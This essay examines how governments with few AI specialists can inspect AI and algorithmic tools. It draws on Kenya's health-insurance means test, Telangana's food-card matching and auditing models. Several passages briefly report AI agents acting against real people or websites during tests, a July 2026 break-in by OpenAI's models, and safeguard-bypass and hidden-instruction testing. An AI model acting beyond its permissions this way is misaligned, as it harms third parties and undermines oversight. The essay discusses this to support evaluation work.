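*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments without a leading AI developer have written into their laws, guidance and strategies. It covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Peru, Nigeria and Kenya. In June and July 2026 the researchers searched official texts for rules on general-purpose AI. A language model helped with 471 of the 587 entries in their database, and a researcher checked each of those against the original text.

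A study of 20 jurisdictions found 136 provisions about testing AI or checking claims about it, in 16 of them. Only six of the provisions are in binding law. Thirty make a national authority responsible for the evaluation, and 23 set up institutes, testing programmes or toolkits without obliging anyone to test anything. Ninety provide for self-assessment, in which developers or users check their own systems.

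Schwab and colleagues conclude that states are building the capacity to evaluate AI faster than they are requiring AI to be evaluated. This makes some sense, because a regulator that can't run a test will struggle to judge a company's results. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings, and the rest depend on others to take their advice.

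These counts are based on documents rather than working institutes, and the study did not record staff or budgets. One long strategy can produce several entries even if the government has nobody to carry it out. The sample also includes Britain and other rich countries that can do a good deal of testing themselves. It leaves out rules on the narrower scoring tools that many welfare agencies use.

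The table gives some of the arrangements outside Europe.

| Jurisdiction | Main arrangement | What happens if nobody tests |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Published test methods and free tools | Nothing, because using them is voluntary |
| United Arab Emirates | Central bank guidance that tells financial firms to have outside experts review their AI providers' cybersecurity every year | A firm that ignores the guidance risks its licence |
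| Japan | Tests and checks for suppliers that sell generative AI to the government | The supplier may lose the sale |
| Nigeria | A draft bill under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors | Nothing yet, because the bill has not passed |
| South Africa | None; the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 | Nothing |

The Emirati and Japanese arrangements look easiest to copy for a country with few specialists, because they use power the state already has over banks and suppliers. They don't guarantee a good test, though. An AI provider could pass a cybersecurity review even if its product treats a bank's customers unfairly.

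Bills in Nigeria, Kenya, Brazil and Chile are more ambitious and would place binding duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. If Nigeria's passes, the regulator will still have to find competent auditors to accredit.

### What foreign tests leave out

Suppose the benefits office were in Nairobi and many of its claimants wrote in Swahili. The supplier's accuracy figures would probably come from letters in English, and the tool might do worse on those in Swahili.

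In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise on differences between languages, with partners including Japan, Britain and Kenya. They put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also found that a language model's marks differed from people's. Testing is more expensive if a country can't trust automatic marking in its own language and has to pay people to read the answers. The exercise was about harmful answers, however, so the Nairobi office would still not know whether its tool could summarise a letter in Swahili.

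Most countries also have no agreement with a developer for early access. Britain has one, but its institute temporarily lost access in autumn 2026 at the White House's request. A country without an agreement can test a closed model only once the model is on sale, under the same usage limits as other customers. Countries can't necessarily rely on outside evaluators instead, because these concentrate on American and Chinese models and may never test a local product.

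Exchange rates can also make testing more expensive, because leading developers usually set their prices in dollars. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's Summary Report on National Government 2023/2024* (2025) gives Kenya's exchange rate as about 130 shillings to the dollar. At that rate, the advanced mathematics test that cost $125,606 for nine models would cost about 16 million shillings. If the shilling then lost a fifth of its value, the same test would cost a quarter more in shillings. Kenya's embassies lost 854 million shillings in a year because their budgets were in shillings and their bills were in other currencies. A testing unit in the same position might have to stop halfway through its repeat tests.

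### A contract that favours the supplier

Kenya's new digital health system shows how a contract can make inspection harder. In 2024 the mobile phone company Safaricom announced that it would build the system with Apeiro, from the United Arab Emirates, and Konvergenz, another Kenyan firm, according to Nation's *The men controlling public systems with billions*. The contract is worth 104.8 billion shillings, or about $800 million. The Office of the Auditor-General found that the contract forbids the health department to develop a competing system and sends disputes to arbitration under the rules of a London court. The contract also doesn't specify how many clinics will get the system.

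International companies often prefer arbitration abroad because they don't want to rely on a customer's own courts. But arbitration abroad could make it slow and expensive for a ministry to enforce even a simple right to see records. The auditor thought disputes should go to Kenya's procurement review board.

According to The Standard's *Gathungu says MPs have final say on her SHA ownership report*, the auditor general also found that a private entity owns the system and its intellectual property. The auditor's published summary includes the ban on a rival system but doesn't mention ownership. David Ndii, the president's chief economic adviser, replied that the government had not spent the money, because the sum is user fees payable over ten years, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *David Ndii Dismisses Reports That Govt Spent Ksh104 Billion on SHA System*. The auditor's summary also describes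 a plan to pay through fees, which supports his point about the money, but his reply doesn't address the contract's restrictions.

Under the proposed funding model, a 2.5% charge on members' health insurance contributions would pay for part of the system. The suppliers could therefore benefit if the government's formula set those contributions too high, which is a good reason to have somebody else check the formula.

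### Kenya's means test

Since October 2024, Kenya's Social Health Authority has used that formula to decide what people without a regular payslip must pay for public health insurance. More than 80% of Kenya's workers are in informal jobs, and the state has no reliable record of what they earn. The authority therefore estimates a household's means from 43 details, such as its roof, its toilet and whether it owns a radio, and charges 2.75% of the estimate.

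Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, explains the method, a linear regression with separate versions for towns and the countryside. Each fact has a weight, and the formula adds them up:

log(estimated spending per person) = constant + weight₁ × fact₁ + … + weight₄₃ × fact₄₃

The weights come from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households that recorded both these facts and what each household consumed.

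In August 2025 the reporters asked for the formula, the list of facts and the weights. The authority ignored them until Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to reply, and in November it released everything except the weights. But the reporters could get the survey from the national statistics bureau, so they calculated their own weights from 80% of its households and tested the result on the other 20%.

The rebuilt formula overestimated the means of 80% of the poorest households and assessed only 16% correctly. Of the households in the poorest 40%, it placed 39% above that group. It would have set the charge for one elderly farming couple, who sometimes skipped meals, at more than two and a half times the correct amount, partly because they owned a radio and had a covered toilet.

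This kind of error is hard to avoid with linear regression. Two families with the same roof and radio get similar estimates even if one has just lost its harvest, so the estimates bunch around the average. How much they bunch depends on R-squared, the share of the variation in spending that the formula explains. In an ordinary regression, the standard deviation of the estimates equals that of the true values multiplied by the square root of R-squared. R-squared was 0.46 in the countryside and 0.66 in towns, so the estimates were only about 68% and 81% as spread out as real spending, on a logarithmic scale. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the spending of the poorest households and underestimate that of the richest.

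The authority may have adjusted its version of the formula in ways it didn't disclose, and people may answer its online form differently from the survey, so the real error rates could be higher or lower. The reporters also didn't compare the formula with other ways of setting contributions. Still, they used the authority's own description and the survey it named, so their findings are much better evidence than a collection of complaints.

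The government had reason to expect the problem. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes a document by IDinsight, a consultancy that examined the system just before its launch. IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and said that the survey included very few people from the poorest areas. It proposed changes that it expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. When the reporters tried those changes on the 2021 survey, the share of these households in the correct band fell from 54% to 47%. IDinsight had tested the changes on its own survey, which may explain the difference.

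David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government had chosen to assess the rich correctly even if that meant overcharging the poor. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little will never report it, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal. That is true, but it makes the people with the least time and money responsible for correcting the government's mistakes.

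The authority says its current model is equitable and protects poor households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). It also calls this type of means test a globally recognised best practice and says it consulted universities and other experts (People Daily, *SHA defends AI means testing system after expose*). Other countries do use such tests, but that doesn't show how often this one overcharges poor Kenyans.

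A lack of technical skill doesn't fully explain what happened. Kenya had the survey, and a competent statistician could have run the reporters' main test before the launch. Nobody who understood the problem seems to have had the power to stop the system. One source told Africa Uncensored that health ministry staff had resisted it, but that pressure to introduce it came from "a very high place".

A court did have that power over another Kenyan means test, which sorts students into five bands to set their scholarships and loans. In December 2024 the High Court declared the whole funding model unconstitutional because it discriminated against students. The government's funding bodies appealed, and the case was still pending when the Office of the Auditor-General published its report in March 2025.

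### Telangana's food cards

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check whether families qualify for subsidised food. It searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family doesn't qualify, such as owning a car or having a government job. Names and addresses vary a lot between the databases, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes how it wrongly matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The rickshaw puller's wife, Bismillah Bee, lost her right to cheap rice. A test on names from another country would probably not have revealed this weakness.

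The reporters asked for the source code under India's right-to-information law. The state refused because the company that built the system had "rights over" it. Spain's government gave similar reasons for withholding the BOSCO code, though Spain owned that program.

In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to send officials to verify about 1.9 million food cards it had cancelled since 2016. By July, 491,899 families had applied for a check. The state had processed 205,734 of the applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. At that rate, about 37,000 of the families who applied would get their cards back.

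The true error rate could be higher or lower than 7.5%. Only about a quarter of the cancelled cards led to an application, and some wrongly excluded families may never have heard about the check. Families who applied may also have been more likely than others to have a good case. Some of the mistakes may have come from officials, not the software. The state had said that a car or house was linked to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, but that is a different measure, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

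The state's top IT official, Jayesh Ranjan, defended Samagra Vedika. He said the old in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that several departments had found the system very accurate. Corruption was a real problem, but the state did not release the data behind the accuracy claim. The state has since used the same technology to issue new food cards, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*.

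The court's check required no AI specialists. A state with few programmers may still have thousands of local officials who can visit a house and see whether there is a car outside. Before cancelling any cards, Telangana could have sent them to a random sample of 400 families that the system had marked as ineligible. If 30 of those families had turned out to be eligible, the state would have known that the error rate was probably between 5% and 11%. One official making ten visits a day could have finished in 40 days.

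The Indian state of Haryana has had problems like Telangana's. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a family database there that listed living people as dead.

### Brazil's courts

Brazil has made some progress without a general AI law. Its National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, adopted a binding resolution in 2025 that requires audits of the impact assessments for AI that courts use. Courts must also report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. This reporting rule is one of only three provisions Schwab and colleagues found in their sample that set both a deadline for reporting an incident and a consequence for failing to report it. The other two are the EU's. But the judiciary is supervising itself, and the resolution doesn't cover ministries or welfare agencies.

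Brazil's supreme audit institution, the federal audit court, could look at those. It already uses AI, including a tool called Alice that searches public tenders for signs of irregularities. Staff who can run and check such a tool have many of the skills they would need to test another agency's.

### The choices open to a state

A government with little testing capacity can rely on foreign tests, work with its neighbours, use models it can examine itself, or adopt less AI. It can also combine these approaches.

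Relying on foreign tests is by far the cheapest option, and it makes sense for the most severe risks. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can probably do so in any country, so Kenya would gain little by repeating the test. Bengio and colleagues gather much of this evidence in one report, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. But other governments decide what to test and publish, and their results won't show whether a tool can read a Swahili letter or match Indian names.

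Regional arrangements could deal with some of that. Several East African countries use Swahili, so they could share the cost of writing and marking a set of test questions. Countries that made the same demands of suppliers would also have more influence than one small buyer. Kenya already belongs to the international network that ran the ten-language exercise. However, Schwab and colleagues warn that the richer member of such partnerships tends to choose the agenda and the methods. A shared test might show that a model understands Swahili, but benefit rules differ between countries, so each would have to check whether a summary had left out something that mattered under its own law.

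Open-weight models solve the problem of access. A ministry can run one on its own computers, keep claimants' letters in the country and test the model for as long as it likes. The developer can't change or withdraw that copy, so a test result stays valid until the ministry changes something. The ministry can also train the model further on local documents.

The computing may be affordable. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At about $2.50 an hour per chip, a 100-hour test would cost about $500, or 65,000 shillings. Running the model every day for a whole country would cost much more, and the ministry would have to secure and maintain it without a supplier's help.

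Few ministries employ anyone who could learn much by examining an open model's 70 billion weights, and the developer may not have released the training data. The Kenyan reporters found faults in a much simpler formula without having even its 43 weights, because they had data on thousands of households for which the right answers were known, and they knew how to use it. A ministry would learn little from an open model without similar data and skills, which would let it learn a lot even about a closed one.

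An open model may also be worse at the local language. On IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages that David Adelani and colleagues first published in 2024, the best open-weight model scored less than two-thirds as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, so a ministry should compare current models before it chooses.

The remaining option is to adopt less AI. In *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), Amnesty International argues that governments should not use a system that poses significant human rights risks they cannot sufficiently reduce. This rule would protect people from tools that nobody has checked, and a state can follow it without any specialists. It may also be easier to follow before AI is widely used. Bengio and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia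 and Latin America, although governments there may be adopting it faster than the public.

But refusing a tool leaves the old system in place, and that may be unfair too. Kenya used to charge informal workers a flat 500 shillings a month, which was hardest on the poorest, and Telangana's officials could favour whom they liked. A state could instead let a tool flag cases, but require an official to check each one before anything is taken away. In Telangana, a family's food card would have stayed valid until somebody had visited. Some families who didn't qualify would have received cheap rice for a few more months, whereas Bismillah Bee had gone without it for more than seven years by January 2024 and was still waiting.

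## Should inspection capacity be pooled, spread out or left with a few expert bodies?

Reporters in Kenya used a household survey to find the faults in a health insurance formula, and officials in Telangana found wrongly cancelled food cards by checking on families. Neither method would show whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent, because testing for that takes a secure laboratory and secret knowledge. Some inspection therefore has to happen close to where a public body uses a tool, and some can happen only in a few specialised places. Governments have to decide how much inspection to do in each setting and who should pay for it.

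### The case for a few expert bodies

Skilled testers are so scarce that spreading them out could leave nobody able to do the hardest work. Suppose a country has 20 people who can test a general-purpose model well. In one institute, they could share a secure network, check one another's results and specialise. If 20 ministries each hired one, every tester would work alone and probably spend much of the week on procurement paperwork.

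Badly run tests can also mislead. *Every Eval Ever* gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B model, which scored 63.7 on a broad multiple-choice exam in one report and 48.8 in another because the testing software differed. An office that saw only the higher score would have thought much better of the model than one that saw only the lower score, and neither would have known there was a problem.

Some tests are dangerous, which is another reason to keep the work in a few places. AI agents have acted against real people or websites during tests at both Britain's institute and Irregular, two of the most experienced testers. Fifty less experienced laboratories would probably have more accidents. They would also have more staff who could leak test questions about weapons, and developers would have good reason to worry about sharing unreleased models with so many laboratories.

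Repeating expensive tests also wastes money. Hugging Face describes a developer paying for a set of tests, a university paying to repeat part of it, an auditor paying again, and a journalist paying to check the published ranking. Some repetition is useful because it catches mistakes, but if the four don't share their records, they will mostly pay for the same information.

### The case for spreading the work

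Many of the most harmful errors depend on local facts. A central laboratory could test Telangana's software thoroughly without learning that the state's databases contain several spellings of the same person's name, or that claimants in one district often ask a relative to fill in the form. People who work with those records every day are more likely to think of testing for such problems.

A small group of testers may also share blind spots. Suppose a skilled tester misses a certain kind of fault one time in five. Two testers who work independently would both miss it only one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2). But if they learned the same methods from the same people, the second might miss nearly everything the first did, so both would still miss the fault close to one time in five. Bommasani and colleagues argue that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs,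 and that the people most harmed by AI often have very different backgrounds from its developers.

Whoever controls access to AI models can also withdraw it. Britain's institute reportedly went 17 days without early access to new American models, and the country had no second body with access. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the French developer Mistral's complaint about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral has an interest in saying this, because it publishes its models' weights and had just received a failing safety grade, but the complaint applies equally to a handful of evaluators.

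Adding more testers won't by itself widen the range of systems tested, though, because outside testers tend to choose the same famous products. In the database behind *Every Eval Ever*, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

### The case for pooling

Under a pooled arrangement, public bodies would share the tests whose results hold everywhere and do the others themselves. They could share one good test of whether each version of a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, because the result doesn't depend on which office opens the document. Each office would measure its own rate of wrong flags, because claimants and records differ between offices.

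Offices can pool local cases too. In the earlier example, the benefits office received about 490 sound claims a year that a relative or carer had filled in. It would need about 2,200 such claims to have a good chance of detecting the difference between a false positive rate of 7% for that group and 5% for everyone else. Five similar offices with the same benefit rules would receive 2,450 a year between them. Labelling the claims from both groups would take 2,200 staff hours, or 440 per office, which is about what one office would spend on the much cruder test it could run alone.

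But a pooled average can hide a serious local problem. If the rate for carers' claims is 5% in four offices and 15% in the fifth, the average is 7%, the same as if all five offices had a rate of 7%. The fifth office could detect a gap that large from its own claims, using only about 140 from each group. This is the best argument for combining shared tests with local checks, because each can find problems that the other would miss.

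Pooling seems the best arrangement for inspecting the tools that public bodies buy, despite its risks. A mistake in a shared test affects everyone who relies on it, and suppliers may train their products to pass the test. Tests of dangerous abilities should stay with a few expert bodies, though two or three that use different methods would be safer than one.

### Seven remedies

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to make inspection cheaper, easier or more trustworthy. Each deals with only part of the problem.

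| Remedy | Shortage it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared formats for results | Money | Contributors leave out important details |
| Open testing software | Money and some skill | Users still need test cases, access and a programmer |
| A public testing laboratory | Skill, money and independence | It tests the product, not one office's use of it |
| Accredited private assurers | Skill | The company under inspection often pays |
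| Joint purchasing | Access and money | Many offices may end up with the same faulty product |
| Legal protection for outside testers | Independence and some access | It doesn't open systems that outsiders can't reach |
| A legal duty to give access | Access | Somebody still has to do the testing |

Only joint purchasing and a public laboratory do much about the shortage of local data, and only if offices contribute their own cases.

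### Shared results and shared software

*Every Eval Ever* sets out a common format for test results. A record lists who ran the test, whether they worked for the developer, which model they used and how they accessed it, what settings they chose, and whether a high score is good or bad. It can also include every question and answer. Programs convert results from three widely used testing tools, so contributors don't have to retype them. If two records conflict, the database keeps both.

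The format has already helped explain conflicting results. The project's researchers reran 14 tests on three models and compared their results with the published ones, answer by answer. In one test, the two runs used different examples despite following the same recipe. In another, one model's published answers were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. Average scores would have shown a difference but not these causes.

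Many records are too incomplete for this kind of check. For 98% of the database's results, nobody recorded which service or software ran the model, although this can change the model's answers. Sharing is voluntary, and a developer can leave out the settings it used.

The savings so far are also modest. By the project's estimate, rerunning every test in the database would cost only about $1 to $1.60 per result. The estimate is deliberately low, but it suggests that most of the shared results were cheap to produce. Reuse would save much more on long tests of agents. Hugging Face, which hosts the database, argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. This seems too optimistic, since filtering out the easiest and hardest tasks can already cut an agent test by half or more, but reuse keeps the hard tasks.

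Open software helps with an earlier stage, building the test. Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, lets a tester combine a set of cases, instructions for putting them to a model, and a method of scoring the answers. A benefits office could replace the cases with its own labelled claims and keep most of the rest. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States.

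That shows testers find the software useful, but not that their tests are better. Sharing software removes one source of conflicting scores, but an error in it may give everyone the same wrong answer. Users also need someone who can write code, which rules out many small councils unless a neighbouring council or a contractor helps.

### A public laboratory for all buyers

The best precedent for a central laboratory is NIST, the American standards institute, which has tested commercial face recognition products since the early 2000s. Developers submit working software for free and don't have to reveal the code. NIST runs it on photographs that the developers have never seen and publishes the results, naming each developer.

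In 2018 NIST reported that the best face recognition software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. Advances in neural networks explain much of that improvement, so NIST's testing may deserve little credit for it, but the results showed buyers which products had improved. In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a comparison no police force could have run. When the software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

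Publishing test results didn't ensure that buyers acted on them. The Home Office commissioned its test of Britain's police database software four years after NIST had shown that such differences were common. A central laboratory also can't test the threshold a police force will choose or whether officers will treat a match as proof.

Face recognition suits this approach unusually well because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, in any country. American agencies also held millions of photographs of people whose identities they knew. A similar laboratory could test tools that transcribe handwriting or translate letters. It could also test summaries of benefit claims if welfare offices supplied old cases and experienced staff agreed on what each summary should contain. The results would be less useful to offices with different benefit rules, and the laboratory would need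 to keep the cases private.

Such a laboratory would need funding that doesn't depend on its findings. A possible model is Illinois's new AI safety law, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which requires large developers to pay a share of what the state spends on running the law. A government could similarly charge everyone who sells it decision tools, so that suppliers paid for testing without choosing the tester. Independence from ministers is harder to arrange. The American institute that tests frontier models is part of NIST, and an executive order has made it unclear whether the institute can publish its results.

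### Accredited assurers and who pays them

Private firms could supply far more testers than a public laboratory. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain's AI assurance industry, which includes everything from model testing to compliance advice, has 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government's 2025 roadmap for making the industry more professional came with an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. These figures don't measure the quality of the industry's work. A public body without its own specialists can't easily tell whether a firm is competent or just persuasive, and accreditation is meant to solve that problem.

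Accreditation requires agreed methods, which AI testing mostly lacks. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. That is a fair description of the present, but a guaranteed market may create the profession. New York removed a similar requirement from its law after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

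The Illinois audits will leave developers considerable control. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that a developer hires the auditor, then removes whatever it thinks it must to protect trade secrets or security before sending the report to the state. The law gives the state no explicit right to see the full version, though the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The penalty for a first failure to arrange an audit is up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which New York's law starts to treat a developer as large.

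Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. The campaign group means this as reassurance, but financial audit has a mixed record. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a regulator to inspect auditors. The regulator found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a gap in the evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, these gaps occurred in a long-established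 profession with detailed standards and a powerful regulator.

A similar problem has arisen with medical devices. European manufacturers choose and pay an approved inspection body, often a private company, to check their riskier products. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. EU law now requires some unannounced inspections.

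The most useful evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

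The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than testing an AI model. But the experiment suggests that governments should worry at least as much about who chooses and pays the assurer as about the assurer's qualifications. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee AI auditors, but developers would still hire them.

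The benefits office could avoid part of this problem by hiring the assurer itself. The assurer would then work for the buyer, who needs to know about the faults. But a manager who has already promised the tool to a minister may also want it to pass. A national fund that assigned assurers to offices would protect against that.

### Buying together

A supplier can refuse one council's request for a test copy and lose little, but refusing would be much harder if 40 councils made the same request and none would buy without one. Councils that buy together can also share the cost of a lawyer and an analyst, which few could afford alone.

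Public agencies can more easily share a form for suppliers than a willingness to refuse those who leave it incomplete. The 23-question form that Kuehnert and colleagues studied comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies that San José started in 2023. More than half of the completed forms in the study reported no performance results. The coalition has saved each agency the work of writing its own questions, but suppliers will keep leaving answers blank if agencies buy from them anyway. A large buyer can demand testing rights, as the American government does in its new contract clause, but it is too soon to say whether agencies will use them.

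If 40 councils choose the same product, any fault that the shared test misses will reach all of them. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on common test terms but choosing products separately, or by introducing a jointly bought product in two or three councils first.

### Protection for outside testers

Many researchers have accounts on the AI systems they want to test but risk punishment for testing them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that company rules bar researchers from trying to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test AI in good faith.

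American law gives these testers only partial protection. The Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but researchers can't enforce that policy in court. Copyright law has an exemption for security research, but it probably still forbids breaking a digital lock for other kinds of AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Someone who breaks a lock to test a benefits tool for bias might therefore have less protection than someone who does so to check whether its data could be stolen.

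Companies can offer protection voluntarily. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, has published a template called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from its terms of service and promises not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop reports that the template builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier protections for security research. But it covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so if the benefits supplier adopted it, the developer of the underlying model could still act against a researcher.

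*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by disclose.io, found no safe harbor for security researchers in any of ten state bills on frontier AI, four of them already law. None of the bills would punish researchers directly, but disclose.io, which campaigns for such protections, worries that developers will refuse more security questions to show that they are reducing risks. It prefers Connecticut's law, which at least separates authorized tests from crimes by counting something as a cyberattack only if the person lacks permission.

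A model's safeguards can still block testers who have legal protection. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, commercial models' safeguards blocked its first attempts to analyse the evidence, and staff switched to an open-weight model. There is also little direct evidence of how many useful tests a safe harbor would produce. It would cost the public almost nothing, though, and would help people who are independent of the developer. It would mostly help with testing public chatbots, because outsiders have no account on internal tools such as a benefits office's.

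### A duty to give access

Voluntary access lasts only as long as a company wants it to. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at certain danger thresholds. Companies could go back on a promise of access just as easily. The American executive order on testing before release also relies on companies volunteering, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether it offers them enough in return.

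The EU can already compel access to models, but its power to fine developers is too new to show how well this works. It has more experience requiring outside audits of large online platforms. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audits as part of the same trend. A New York bill, still in committee in August, would go further than Illinois by giving outside verifiers access to unredacted material and requiring them to have state accreditation from 2029.

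These laws could create more work than the available testers can do. The Massachusetts Senate has proposed an independent evaluation of each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. If the rule covered six developers and four categories, it would require at least 72 evaluations a year. Evaluators might do many of them badly, or repeat the previous report with a new date. A longer interval, with an extra test after any major change to a model, would make better use of the people available.

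The duties states impose on AI developers may not last either. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers.

Access to frontier models would also not help the benefits office much, since its wrong flags may come from the supplier's scoring step. The office would gain more from a law requiring suppliers of government decision tools to provide a test copy, accept cases in bulk and keep records of each version. Canada's directive already gives federal departments much of this. Small suppliers might object to the expense, but a company that develops such a tool needs a test copy for its own work.
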